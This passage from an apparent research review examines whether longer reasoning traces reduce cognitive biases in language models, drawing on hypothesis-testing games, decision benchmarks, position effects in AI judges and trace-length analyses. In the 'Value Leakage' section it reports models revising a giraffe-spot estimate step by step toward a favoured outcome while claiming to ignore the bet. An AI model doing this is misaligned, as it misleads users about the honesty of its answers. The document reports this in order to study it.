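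The ratio mostly describes games the models lost, because it counts tests up to the first correct guess in a won game but all 45 tests in a lost one. For Qwen3-32B, lost games account for roughly 85% of the tests with thinking on and 95% with it off, including long stretches in which the model may have been stuck. The fall also appears in won games, from 0.17 to 0.10 for the 8B model, from 0.60 to 0.13 for the 14B and from 0.54 to 0.24 for the 32B. But the figures for won games without thinking come from very few games, because many of those wins involved no tests.

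Jhaveri and colleagues ran significance tests on their special prompts and their fine-tuning, but not on the switch between modes. A rough calculation that treats the 80 games as independent suggests that luck is unlikely to explain the smallest model's gain, from 5 wins to 17, but could easily explain the largest model's gain, from 26 to 33. The games reuse 20 starting triples, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat greater.

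### Wins before and after the first test

The total success rate reflects both how well a model tests its hypotheses and how often it names the right rule before testing anything. A correct first guess depends on which pattern the model notices first, not on how well it tests. Jhaveri and colleagues report the rate of correct first guesses, so readers can subtract it from the total.

| Model | Thinking | Right at the first guess | Right only after testing | Share of remaining games won |
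| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 1 | 4 | 5% |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 7 | 10 | 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | Off | 14 | 4 | 6% |
| Qwen3-14B | On | 10 | 17 | 24% |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 18 | 8 | 13% |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 12 | 21 | 31% |

Qwen3-32B wins 10% of all games after its first guess without thinking, and 26% with thinking. This gain, in the part of the game that requires evidence, is much larger than the gain in total success, which rises from 33% to 41%. Across the three models, thinking raises the share of wins among games not won on the first guess from 16 in 207 to 48 in 211, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance.

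First guesses, by contrast, got slightly worse in the two larger models. The best possible success rate for a first guess is about 25%, because four games with different rules share each starting triple and the model can't tell them apart at the start. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B came close to that limit at 22.5%, so about nine in ten of its first guesses named one of the four rules in the group. With thinking on, about six in ten did. Perhaps thinking longer about three numbers leads the model to more elaborate patterns, though the difference is only six games.

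GPT-4o is an extreme case. It won nine of 80 games (11%), all with a correct first guess. In each of the other 71 games, it ran 45 tests without finding the rule, so its success rate is not evidence that it tests well.

The subtraction shows when the gain arises, but not how. A model might choose more informative triples, draw better conclusions from the answers, or just announce a wider range of rules. The last possibility is a real concern because guesses carry no penalty, and counting the distinct rules each model announced would help settle it.

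### Comparing models and switching modes

*Failing to Falsify* contains two statements that seem to conflict. In the introduction, Jhaveri and colleagues write that recent models with longer reasoning traces show much stronger performance "as well as lower confirmation bias". In the results, they write that the gains from thinking mode "are not driven by reduced confirmation bias".

The two statements rest on different comparisons. The introduction compares models with one another, and its claim holds among the reasoning models. QwQ-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro win more games than the Qwen3 models with thinking on, and they also have higher I:C ratios. The results section compares each Qwen3 model with thinking on and off. A model can have a higher ratio than other thinking models even if thinking lowered its own.

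The introduction's statement is too broad even as a comparison between models. The average I:C ratio is 0.30 over the six thinking settings and 0.44 over the other five, so the thinking group shows more confirmation bias on this measure. Qwen3-14B with thinking off has the highest ratio, 0.72, but won fewer than a quarter of its games.

In the plain game, the rank correlation between I:C ratio and success is about 0.66 among the six thinking settings and 0.80 among the five non-thinking settings, but only about 0.1 across all eleven. Although these samples are tiny, Jhaveri and colleagues also find a positive correlation within each group when they add runs with modified prompts. So models that test against their guesses more tend to succeed more often than others in the same mode, but switching thinking on raises success while lowering the ratio.

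This helps explain how Bertolazzi and colleagues, who never switched thinking on or off within a model, could find such a strong link between negative tests and success. None of the OpenAI reasoning models that stood out in their game were tested on the number game, and OpenAI's training may encourage negative testing where Alibaba's does not. Reasoning training may also have changed how Qwen3 tests hypotheses, whether thinking is on or off.

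### The Blicket game

Jhaveri and colleagues repeated the comparison on a task from developmental psychology. A machine turns on when certain objects, called blickets, are on it, and the player has to find out which objects are blickets and how they combine. *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, 2025) provided the text version of the game and describes a bias in language models towards "OR" rules, under which any one blicket turns the machine on.

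The 192 games had four or eight objects, of which two or three were blickets. The rule was AND (all the blickets must be present), OR (at least one must be present) or XOR (exactly one must be present). A correct guess had to name the exact set of blickets and the rule. As before, a model alternated between guesses and tests for 45 turns and got feedback only on its tests.

| Model | Success, thinking off | Success, thinking on | I:C, thinking off | I:C, thinking on |
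| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 11% | 32% | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-14B | 25% | 50% | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64% | 57% | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Llama 70B (instruction-tuned, then distilled) | 78% | 41% | 0.82 | 0.43 |

The results are much less consistent than in the number game. Thinking helps the two smaller Qwen3 models a good deal but does not help the largest, the 32B model, whose drop from 64% to 57% is small enough to be chance. The distilled Llama does far worse than the instruction-tuned one, a difference that chance cannot explain. But the two models have different weights, so something in the distillation other than longer traces could be responsible. QwQ-32B reaches 80%, so a reasoning model of moderate size can play this game well.

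These results also fit the falsification view better. Success and the I:C ratio move in the same direction in every row except Qwen3-14B's, or three of the four. In the number game, they moved in opposite directions in all four corresponding pairs. A defender of the view could reasonably say that thinking helps here when it leaves negative testing intact but not when it suppresses such testing, though four pairs are limited evidence.

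The I:C ratio is also harder to interpret in this game, because it depends on the type of rule the player believes in. A positive test is a set of objects that should turn the machine on if the player's guess is right. If the player believes that two particular objects are both necessary, a quarter of all possible sets are positive tests, compared with three quarters if it believes either one is enough (an OR rule). A player choosing sets at random would have an I:C ratio of 3 under the first belief and 0.33 under the second. A model that favours OR rules will therefore tend to have a low ratio, whether or not it is trying to falsify its guesses.

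*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that thinking can help in this kind of game when models decide for themselves how long to explore. Each game had four objects, two of which worked the machine under either an AND or an OR rule. DeepSeek's reasoning model found the full solution in 8 of 24 AND games and all 24 OR games, while its chat model found it in 1 and 11. The study does not establish whether the two models share weights, so the gap may come from other differences between them rather than from thinking. Reasoning models also varied widely on the AND rule. GPT-5 solved 22 of the 24 games and o4-mini only 6.

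Samiei and colleagues measured how far each test reduced the number of possible explanations, which started at 32, rather than counting positive and negative tests. If N explanations fit the evidence before a test and M still fit after it, the test gains log₂(N/M) bits of information, so a test that halves the list gains one bit. Whether a test fits the player's favourite explanation doesn't affect this measure, so a model could explore better while its I:C ratio stayed the same or fell.

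### How well the I:C ratio captures falsification-seeking

The number game has a similar problem. Bertolazzi and colleagues object that Jhaveri and colleagues did not design their games to make first guesses too narrow, and did not track how each guess related to the hidden rule. Klayman and Ha showed that a positive test can refute a guess unless the guess lies entirely within the rule or matches it exactly. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge the point but reply that their hidden rules are generally broad, as Wason's was.

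Most of the rules are broad, but that does not put the player in Wason's situation. If the player's wrong guess is one of the other three rules in the same group, the four groups give 48 pairings of guess and hidden rule. In 44 of them, some positive test would refute the guess. Usually the two rules overlap only partly, as "all negative" and "descending" do.

Many of the models' guesses were more specific than this, but positive tests could often have refuted them too. In one game the hidden rule was "all positive" and the model guessed that the numbers formed an arithmetic sequence. The triple (−5, −10, −15) fits that guess, so it is a positive test, and the answer would have been no. To find such tests, the player has to change features its guess does not mention, such as the sign. In one of the paper's sample games, the player fails to do this. The hidden rule is "all even", the guess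 is "the second and third numbers are equal", and the player tries (2, 4, 4) and then (4, 6, 6). If it had tried (3, 5, 5), another positive test, it would have learned that the guess was wrong.

So thinking may have led the Qwen3 models to refute more of their guesses even though they ran fewer negative tests. This is easy to check, because Jhaveri and colleagues have published the models' full outputs, and a guess is refuted whenever its Python function and the hidden rule's function give different answers for the same triple. Until someone counts the refuted guesses, the claim that thinking raises success without more *negative testing* has better support than the claim that it does so without more *falsification*.

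Careless play could also raise the ratio with thinking off. A triple chosen with little thought usually won't fit a specific guess, so it will be scored as a negative test. Qwen3-14B had by far the highest ratio among the Qwen3 settings with thinking off, but after a wrong first guess it found the rule in only 4 of 66 games. That is fewer than one would expect if most of its negative tests were deliberate attempts at refutation. If thinking mainly prevents careless tests, it will lower the ratio without changing the model's tendency to look for contrary evidence.

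### Checks on the guesses and the format

Using the ratio also means assuming that a model goes on to test the guess it announces. Jhaveri and colleagues took 100 announcements by Qwen3-8B in thinking mode and, for each, sampled ten new guesses from the same point in the game. On average, 81.6% of the new guesses agreed with the original, and a majority agreed in 88 of the 100 cases. The announced guess is therefore a fair but imperfect guide to the model's current hypothesis.

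The model writes a new trace before it chooses its triple, and may change its hypothesis while doing so. A positive test of the new hypothesis can easily count as a negative test of the old one, which would raise the I:C ratio. The check covers only one model with thinking on. If guesses are less stable with thinking off, part of the higher ratio with thinking off is noise, and the true effect of thinking on negative testing is smaller than it appears in the table.

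The game's format creates a more serious difference between the modes. When a model's answer breaks the required format, the software discards it and asks again. In a sample of 10% of the test set, this happened on 36% to 47% of turns in the thinking settings and on fewer than 1% in the others. Usually, the model had stated a rule when it should have proposed a triple. Since only about half of all turns are tests, a large share of the triples in thinking mode must have come from a second or later attempt.

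Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that the retries do not explain their results, because the retry rate does not correlate strongly with success or with the I:C ratio. But the rate hardly varies within each group, so a correlation there would be hard to detect, and it differs by around 40 percentage points between the groups. Retries might lower the ratio because a model that has just worked out a rule, and then has to supply a triple, may offer one that illustrates the rule. Computing the ratio from first attempts alone would show whether this happens.

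The software also deletes each trace before the next turn, so the model sees its earlier guesses, triples and answers but not the reasoning behind them. If it planned in one trace to vary the order of the numbers next and their signs after that, it would have to come up with the plan again. The comparison still fairly tests what thinking adds within a single turn, but a model that kept its traces might test more systematically.

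The models ran a much larger share of negative tests when they were given specific alternatives, which suggests that their low I:C ratios are not fixed. Jhaveri and colleagues gave the three Qwen3 models, with thinking on, a list of 12 rules that fitted the starting triple and told them that each was equally likely. With this list and only four tests per game, the I:C ratios were 0.55, 0.87 and 1.00 for the 8B, 14B and 32B models, compared with 0.15, 0.19 and 0.14 in the main game with thinking on. The shorter games may account for some of the rise, since the main-game ratios come largely from late tests in losing games. The researchers did not run this version with thinking off, so we don't know whether the two modes would still differ.

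## The view that longer thinking leaves bias in place or adds to it

Thinking usually helped models find hidden rules, regardless of how it affected their choice of tests. A third group of studies looks at judgments, such as estimates, choices between business plans and grades for essays. These studies test whether an irrelevant detail changes a model's answer, and whether the change shrinks when the model thinks. In a study published in October 2026, Kraishan makes the most direct case that thinking does not shrink it. Several other studies found that thinking reduces bias, but most measured a different bias or compared something other than trace length.

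### Thirty management decisions

Kraishan took the 30 stories from an existing benchmark, five for each of the six biases. Seven models from four families (Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen) answered the plain and altered versions of every story ten times at each thinking setting, which came to 12,350 calls in all. Written as a formula, the bias score described earlier is

s = k × (μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1)

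where μ_C and μ_T are the model's average choices in the plain and altered versions, n is the number of options, and k is 1 or −1 and sets the sign. Suppose a story has seven options and k is 1, and the model averages option 5 on the plain version and option 3 on the altered one. Then s = (3 − 5)/6, or about −0.33. The irrelevant detail moved the answer by a third of the scale, but in the opposite direction from people's answers. The main comparisons use the size of the score and ignore its sign, so this model counts as just as biased as one that scored +0.33.

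In all four families, the reasoning model was slightly more biased than its paired model. GPT-5.1 scored 0.299 with thinking on and 0.243 with it off, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.275 against 0.249 for DeepSeek-V3, and the Qwen3 reasoning model scored 0.301 against 0.287 for its pair. The average difference across families was +0.031, which could easily be due to chance (p = .157).

The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from −0.010 to +0.074, so if reasoning reduces bias on stories like these, the reduction is probably no more than about 0.01, against typical scores of 0.25 to 0.30. However, the difference is an average over six biases, so increases in some could hide a real reduction in another.

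Ignoring the sign also makes random variation look like bias. The size of a score can't be negative, so variation between the ten answers pushes it above zero even for an unbiased model. If thinking makes a model's answers more variable, the model will seem more biased. The signed scores avoid this problem, and they show no reliable difference between the reasoning models and their partners either.

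### How much the token counts can show

The requested ceilings were a poor guide to trace length, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 wrote more than 1,000 tokens on average even when the ceiling was zero. The analysis therefore uses the number of tokens each model produced and estimates how much the bias score changes each time the trace doubles in length. No model's bias fell reliably as its traces got longer. Claude's score changed by +0.003 per doubling, which is indistinguishable from zero. GPT-5.1's rose by 0.008 (p = .018), but Kraishan points out that its traces hardly varied in length, so this result in effect compares thinking with not thinking.

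Much the same is true of Claude. Its traces averaged 437 tokens at the lowest ceiling and 620 at the highest. On this scale, going from no tokens to 437 counts as almost nine doublings, while going from 437 to 620 counts as half a doubling. Claude's result is therefore good evidence that switching thinking on did not reduce its bias, but it provides little evidence about whether a trace of 2,000 tokens would do better than one of 500.

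DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 always think, so their results can be used to compare shorter traces with longer ones, but the estimates are imprecise. For Qwen3, one method estimated that bias fell by 0.066 with each doubling of trace length. Over the range of lengths Qwen3 produced, that would remove more than half of its typical bias, but the estimate is not statistically significant (p = .213), and a second method found no trend. The longest traces in the analysis averaged about 3,400 tokens, whereas Qwen3 models working on competition mathematics wrote 16,000 or more in the study by Zhu and colleagues.

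### Biases that run backwards

The direction of the shifts was more consistent than any effect of thinking. These are the average signed scores over all models and settings:

| Bias | What it means in people | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anchoring | Estimates move towards a number they have just seen | +0.163 |
| Availability | Things that come easily to mind seem more likely | −0.035 |
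| Escalation of commitment | They stay with a failing plan because they have invested in it | −0.070 |
| Confirmation | They favour what they already believe | −0.139 |
| Framing | The same outcome appeals more as a gain than as a loss | −0.336 |
| Loss aversion | A loss weighs more than an equal gain | −0.586 |

Only anchoring runs in the same direction as in humans. Four of the other biases run the opposite way in all seven models, and availability does so in six. But each bias was tested with only five stories, so it is hard to generalise beyond them. After correction for multiple tests, only the results for anchoring and framing are statistically reliable. Results varied so much across the loss-aversion stories that even their large average could be due to chance.

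The loss-aversion result also raises doubts about what the bias score measures. Kraishan suggests that the models may simply pick the option with the highest expected value. But a model that did this would give the same answer to both versions of a story if they differed only in an irrelevant detail. So if Kraishan is right, some of the altered stories change something relevant, and the study counts some sensible responses as bias. Better reasoning could then raise the score. This could affect the main comparison, because loss aversion makes up roughly a third of the average bias score.

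This worry is weaker for anchoring, because an arbitrary number should not affect an estimate. Anchoring did not decline with longer traces. An instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered anchoring on all five stories, but only by 0.015 on average, or about a tenth of the effect. This reduction was not quite statistically significant (p = .057).

### Framing questions with a right answer

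Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result for framing in *The Bias is in the Details*. They found that reasoning models resisted framing better than other models of similar size, but found no comparable gain on other biases. They tested 45 models on eight biases, using 220 multiple-choice scenarios written with psychologists. They varied the details and the amount of guidance in the prompt, and collected about 2.8 million responses. They measured a model's resistance to a bias as the share of its responses that did not show the bias.

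Their results include six reasoning models that DeepSeek made by training smaller Qwen and Llama models to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The table compares each with an ordinary model of the same family and size, averaging across the seven biases other than framing.

| Family and size | Framing, ordinary | Framing, reasoning | Other seven, ordinary | Other seven, reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
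| Qwen 1.5B | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Llama 8B | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Llama 70B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Five of the six reasoning models are much less affected by framing than their non-reasoning counterparts, but only the 32B model does better on the other biases as a group. QwQ-32B, Alibaba's reasoning model, also does better than the ordinary 32B Qwen on all eight biases. So the claim that reasoning models improve only on framing holds for most of these pairs, though perhaps not for the strongest Qwen models.

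One likely reason framing improved here but not in Kraishan's study is that the two studies used different kinds of question. To illustrate framing, Knipper and colleagues describe a choice between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. The first surgeon is better, because an 11% mortality rate is an 89% success rate. A model that writes out this calculation will get the answer right, so a trace helps as it does with arithmetic. In Kraishan's stories, the model gives its decision on a scale and there is no correct option to work out, so the results can only show whether the wording changed the answer.

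The two studies also score bias differently. Knipper and colleagues count only responses that show the human bias, so a model that moves in the opposite direction looks resistant, while Kraishan's size score would count it as biased. Both results can therefore be true of one model, as Kraishan notes.

Neither study shows that longer thinking protects a model against framing. Knipper and colleagues compared separately trained models and did not vary the length of their traces. DeepSeek's training of the smaller reasoning models could have improved their answers to framing questions in other ways, for example by teaching them to handle percentages more carefully.

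"Framing" can also refer to the emotional tone of a story, and reasoning models seem neither better nor worse than others at resisting this kind. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested whether an emotional narrative changed decisions that should follow a rule. With the narrative, outcomes differed by −3.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and +0.7% for OpenAI's o3-mini. Neither difference was significant, though the confidence intervals extend about ten points either way. Within each scenario, the shift was zero for both models. The overall differences arose because the models sometimes failed to answer in the required format, which left uneven numbers of usable answers.

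### Position effects in documents and judgments

The strongest evidence that thinking reduces a bias comes from studies of position, including the multiple-choice tests described earlier. Li and colleagues gave models a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and placed that document at five different points in the list. With thinking off, DeepSeek-V3.2's score varied with the document's position by 2.1 percentage points in English and 6.3 in Arabic. The score varied less with thinking on.

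The researchers then looked at 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking on. In 38% of these, the model without thinking had failed to sort out conflicting information in different documents, and in 28% it had missed the most relevant document. The researchers could not explain the remaining third. Because thinking had helped on all 65 questions, these percentages don't measure how often it helps. The results suggest that the model reads the documents more thoroughly when it thinks, which would make the order of the documents matter less.

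Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, found a similar benefit when a model had to choose the better of two answers. They gave Qwen3-4B each pair in both orders, with thinking on and off, and measured how often it made the same choice both times. This consistency rose from 83.4% to 91.3% with thinking on. The gain varied greatly between types of question:

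| Type of question | Consistency, thinking off | Consistency, thinking on | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Difficult chat | 72.8% | 80.0% | 60.1% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 88.9% | 93.4% | 84.2% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning | 76.4% | 96.4% | 77.1% | 96.1% |

Consistency improved most on reasoning questions, where accuracy also rose by 19 points, and did not improve at all on ordinary chat, where accuracy was already high. The two measures are linked, because a judge that picks the better answer in both orders is automatically consistent. At 96% accuracy, there are few pairs left on which its choice could change with the order. This fits the earlier suggestion that thinking reduces the position effect by helping the model find the right answer. When the model is unsure, it may be as sensitive to position as before.

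*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* suggests that its judges favoured the last answer because of their training. The models see long reasoning followed by a conclusion in training, so they may treat an earlier option as a step in the argument and a later one as the conclusion. The researchers also suggest that DeepSeek-V3 had the same preference because DeepSeek's models share training data.

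The result is mixed when a judge grades a single text on a scale. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) asked six models to read a text and choose the best-fitting of five score descriptions. They showed the list in ten orders so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A judge with no position bias would choose each position 20% of the time. On a set of short stories, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B chose the first description 26% of the time, while Google's Gemma-3-27B chose the last 29% of the time.

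Xu and colleagues also ran GPT-OSS-20B on the stories at low, medium and high reasoning effort. They measured bias with the chi-squared statistic, which grows as the choices move further from an even split. The statistic fell from 151 at low effort to 43 at medium, then rose to 58 at high. All three values are far above 9.5, the threshold for significant bias with this number of options. The researchers conclude that more effort does not reliably remove the bias.

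The drop in bias from low to medium effort is much larger than random variation would usually produce, while the rise from medium to high could easily be chance. On Cramér's V, a standard scale from 0 to 1 that adjusts for the number of judgments, the bias is about 0.08 at low effort, 0.04 at medium and 0.05 at high. The result is therefore compatible with some thinking halving the bias and further thinking making no difference. It also concerns only one model on one set of texts, and the requested effort setting may not correspond closely to trace length.

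In a separate test of several judges, asking for a step-by-step check reduced the influence of position by only 8%. Adding two worked reference points to the prompt, one at each end of the scale, reduced it by a third. As with Kraishan's anchoring stories, a specific change to the prompt seems to have helped more than general encouragement to think.

### Studies that measure trace length itself

Most of the evidence for less bias comes from comparing different models, as Knipper and colleagues did, or from switching thinking on and off, as Li and colleagues and Jayarao and colleagues did. These comparisons don't test short traces against long ones, so the results could all be right even if, once a model is thinking, a longer trace leaves bias unchanged or increases it.

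Two studies compared individual traces and found that longer ones tended to come with worse answers. *BiasTrace* (2026) labelled the reasoning of Qwen3 models for several kinds of behaviour, including "overthinking", or excessive deliberation. Traces with that label averaged 885 tokens, compared with 378 for the others. In a regression, the overthinking label and trace length each predicted biased outputs after controlling for the other. The odds of a biased output were about 2.5 times as high for traces labelled as overthinking, and about 4 times as high for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of length.

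*Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) found a much weaker link on three benchmarks of social stereotypes. Answers that followed longer traces were more often wrong, but the correlations between length and correctness ranged from −0.15 to −0.23. Length therefore accounts for between 2% and 5% of the variation in correctness, which makes it a poor guide to whether an answer is biased. The study concludes that the content of the reasoning matters more than its length.

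Correlations like these do not show that length causes bias, since models may write more when a question is difficult. The order of the options can also change the length of the trace. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared an original machine-learning research proposal with a version that contained a planted flaw. When the original came second, several models wrote longer traces and were less confident, even when they chose correctly. A study that found longer traces alongside a position effect could therefore easily mistake the longer traces for the cause.

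When a model in that study picked the original in one order but not in the other, the researchers checked the reason it gave for the correct choice. Claude Opus 4.6 had identified the planted flaw in 92% of these cases, and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 in 76%. The models were therefore not choosing blindly by position, but position seems to have affected whether they noticed the flaw or how much weight they gave it. More thinking could help a model notice the flaw if it leads the model to read the second proposal as carefully as the first.

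*Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) avoids some of the problems of comparing separate traces by following the model's predictions at successive points within a trace. It uses pairs of cases that should receive the same decision and measures the gap between the model's predictions for the two. The model grew more confident about each case as the trace went on. The gap stayed near zero when both predictions moved toward the same decision, but when they moved toward different decisions, it grew until the model was confidently treating the two cases differently. These results are pooled over nine combinations of model and dataset.

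On this account, thinking mainly strengthens whichever conclusion the evidence in the trace already favours. It removes a bias when that evidence is sound and magnifies one when it is skewed, which could explain why the same amount of thinking has opposite effects on different questions. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports economic choices consistent with this account. Having models explain their reasoning strengthened most of their position preferences and generally made their choices more predictable. The change of direction in Qwen3-8B is harder to explain this way.

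*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how evidence in a trace can become skewed. A user asks for the most accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentions a bet that will send money to a bad cause if the estimate is above 40 million and to a good one otherwise. According to the published summary of its trace, Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million. It then revised its assumptions about the number of giraffes and the spots per giraffe, lowering its estimate to 52.6 million, 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million, which it gave as its answer. While doing so, it repeatedly wrote that it was ignoring the bet and giving an honest estimate.

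Each revision looks reasonable by itself, because nobody knows the true number of spots. The bias comes from the direction of the revisions and from stopping once the estimate was below the threshold. If the model had answered immediately, it would have said 54 million, and the bet would have had no visible effect. One trace can't show how common this is, but Betley and colleagues also compared prompts in which the good cause won if the estimate was above the threshold with prompts in which it won if the estimate was below. Most models gave different estimates in the two cases, and the researchers report that Claude models often adjusted their numbers step by step until they reached the side that helped the good cause.

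## Whether a longer trace causes better reasoning or only accompanies it

In the giraffe example, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped revising its estimate once it fell below the threshold. If the first estimate had been below the threshold, the model might have stopped much sooner. The length of a trace depends partly on how the reasoning is going, so comparing long traces with short ones cannot by itself show what effect the extra text has.

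Trace length could be linked to success or bias for several reasons. Extra text may improve the answer, for instance by letting the model check a hypothesis. Hard problems may make models both write more and fail more, so long traces could look harmful even if they help. Developers may train their more capable models to write more, so long traces could accompany better answers without causing them. A model may also stop once it reaches an answer it was already likely to give, in which case the answer determines the length. All of these can be true at once. To separate them, researchers have to change the trace while keeping the model and the question the same.

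### Token counts in solved and unsolved games

Jhaveri and colleagues report how many tokens each model with thinking on, except Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced per turn in the plain number game.

| Model | Task success | Tokens per turn, all games | Solved games | Unsolved games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 1,088 | 958 | 1,123 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% | 1,179 | 992 | 1,274 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% | 1,030 | 843 | 1,161 |
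| Distilled Llama 70B | 35% | 958 | 830 | 1,026 |
| QwQ-32B | 50% | 1,758 | 1,270 | 2,246 |

Every model used 15% to 43% fewer tokens per turn in the games it solved than in those it didn't. But QwQ-32B, which used the most tokens, also solved the most games. Even in its solved games, it used about as many tokens per turn as the other models did in their unsolved games, or more.

A chart with one point for each model would slope upwards from Qwen3-32B to QwQ, while a chart of either model's own games would slope downwards. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. The same thing could happen in an exam if the best students wrote the longest papers, but each student wrote most on the questions they found hardest. The slope between students would reflect differences in ability and habit, while the slope within each student's answers would reflect how hard they found each question. Neither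 slope measures the effect of making a particular student write another page.

The trend across models toward more success with longer traces is also fragile, because it depends on QwQ. Among the other four models, Qwen3-8B wrote slightly longer traces than Qwen3-32B but succeeded about half as often, and the distilled Llama had the shortest traces but the second-highest success rate.

Game length, rather than difficulty, could explain the gap within each model. As with the I:C ratio, the count stops at the first correct guess in a solved game (after 7 to 12 tests on average) but covers all 45 turns in an unsolved one. By turn 40 the model has far more results to fit a rule to than at turn 4, so it would probably write more late in any game, and solved games have few late turns. Solved and unsolved games also differ in their hidden rules. QwQ won 76% of its games with rules about number properties,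 such as "all prime", but only 7% of those with rules about signs. A fairer comparison would match games by hidden rule and turn number, which the published outputs should allow.

The study's modified prompts allow a rough check on whether length matters, because they changed how a model played without changing its weights. When the prompt asked for a second rule covering the triples that did not fit, Qwen3-14B's success rose from 34% to 58%, while its tokens per turn hardly changed (1,179 and 1,192). QwQ won 58% of games with this prompt, using 2,277 tokens per turn, and 59% with another that advised it to try opposites, using 1,465. Jhaveri and colleagues did not design the prompts to test length, but in these cases the models' success clearly depended on something other than how much they wrote.

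### Stopping at a favoured answer

The bet experiment by Betley and colleagues shows in more detail how an answer can determine the length of a trace. They asked each model nine estimation questions, 100 times with the good cause above the threshold and 100 times with it below. The threshold was the model's own median estimate when the prompt mentioned no bet, so an unbiased model should land on the good side half the time. The bias score is 2(p − 0.5), where p is the share of estimates on the good side. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, so roughly 90% of their estimates favoured the good cause. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, with 58% of its estimates on the good side.

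When the researchers sorted each model's traces into five groups by length, the longer traces showed less bias in most models, though not in the Qwen models or Gemini 2.5. For Claude Opus 4.7, the pattern held within eight of the nine questions, so it did not arise merely because some questions produced both long traces and little bias.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that thinking longer makes a model more objective, because most models also wrote more and tried more separate estimates when their first estimate fell on the bad side. At maximum effort, Claude Opus 4.8 finished on the good side in 92% of cases when it started there, and in 48% of cases when it started on the bad side. The 48% counts as no bias on the bias score, but it means that nearly half of the traces that began on the bad side switched sides, compared with 8% of those that began on the good side. Without bias,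 these two rates should be about equal, because the researchers swapped the sides in half of the prompts. A group of traces can therefore contain a lot of biased revision and still have a bias score close to zero.

Longer traces were less biased than shorter ones, but in every model, the last estimate in a trace was more biased than the first. Both patterns would follow if models tend to keep revising results that go against their bias and to accept results that fit it.

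Betley and colleagues also changed the effort setting, and here more thinking does seem to have helped. Higher effort lowered the bias in the bet experiment and in a second task, in which a user asks the model to pick at random between two leisure activities. The experimenter chooses the setting before the model makes any estimate, so a disfavoured first estimate cannot explain the result. This is much better evidence than the correlation with length. However, a model at high effort may reason differently as well as for longer, so it is unclear which change lowered the bias. The result may also be specific to these tasks, because Kraishan found no reliable reduction in bias when he turned thinking on for stories about management decisions.

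### Wrong first guesses

A first guess can lengthen a trace even on questions that test only whether the model gets the right answer. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) made three reasoning models answer questions immediately, 64 times each, and compared these guesses with the answer each model gave after a full trace. The questions involved logic puzzles, competition mathematics and counting letters in words. The researchers use "internal bias" to mean only the model's immediate guess, which was usually wrong.

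In each set of questions, traces were 21% to 43% longer for the half where the model's guesses were further from its reasoned answer. On the logic puzzles, for example, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4,214 tokens in that half and 2,966 in the other.

Harder questions might cause both the bad guesses and the long traces. To check, Dang and colleagues measured how much a model had written when it first reached an answer, and found that this varied little with the size of the gap. Most of the extra text came afterwards, as the model went back over its answer. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation but does not rule it out, because two questions can need equally long traces to reach a first answer and still differ in how easy they are to get wrong.

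The researchers then ran two experiments on a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In one, they deleted the question from the model's input as soon as it had written its first answer, then let it continue. On AIME 2024, the average output fell from 10,796 tokens to 7,706. The first answer came after about 5,023 tokens, so deleting the question cut the text that normally followed that answer by just over half. On the other sets of questions, it cut that text by about a third. Much of the later text evidently did nothing for the answer, since accuracy hardly changed on the letter-counting questions and rose on the harder ones. The gain on AIME was only one extra problem out of 30 in the 2024 set and three in the 2025 set.

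Deleting the question also removes what the model needs to check its work, so it might shorten traces even if the first guess played no part. A result more specific to the guess is that the deletion narrowed the difference in trace length between questions with bad first guesses and questions with good ones. On AIME 2024, traces for questions with bad guesses were 43% longer before the deletion and 13% longer after it.

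In the other experiment, the researchers changed the guess itself. They fine-tuned the model on 50 rewordings of a statement that answered one letter-counting question, then asked it that question.

| Training statements | Average length in tokens | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers to the test questions | 455 | 83.4% |
| Wrong answers to other questions | 356 | 89.5% |
| Right answers to the test questions | 412 | 76.6% |
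| Right answers to other questions | 601 | 67.0% |

The top two rows use questions the model originally guessed well, and the bottom two use questions it originally guessed badly. Wrong beliefs made the traces longer and the answers worse, while right beliefs made the traces shorter and the answers better. This is strong evidence that a mistaken belief can cause both a long trace and a wrong answer. In a study that only compares traces, longer traces will then be associated with wrong answers, regardless of how the extra text affects the answer.

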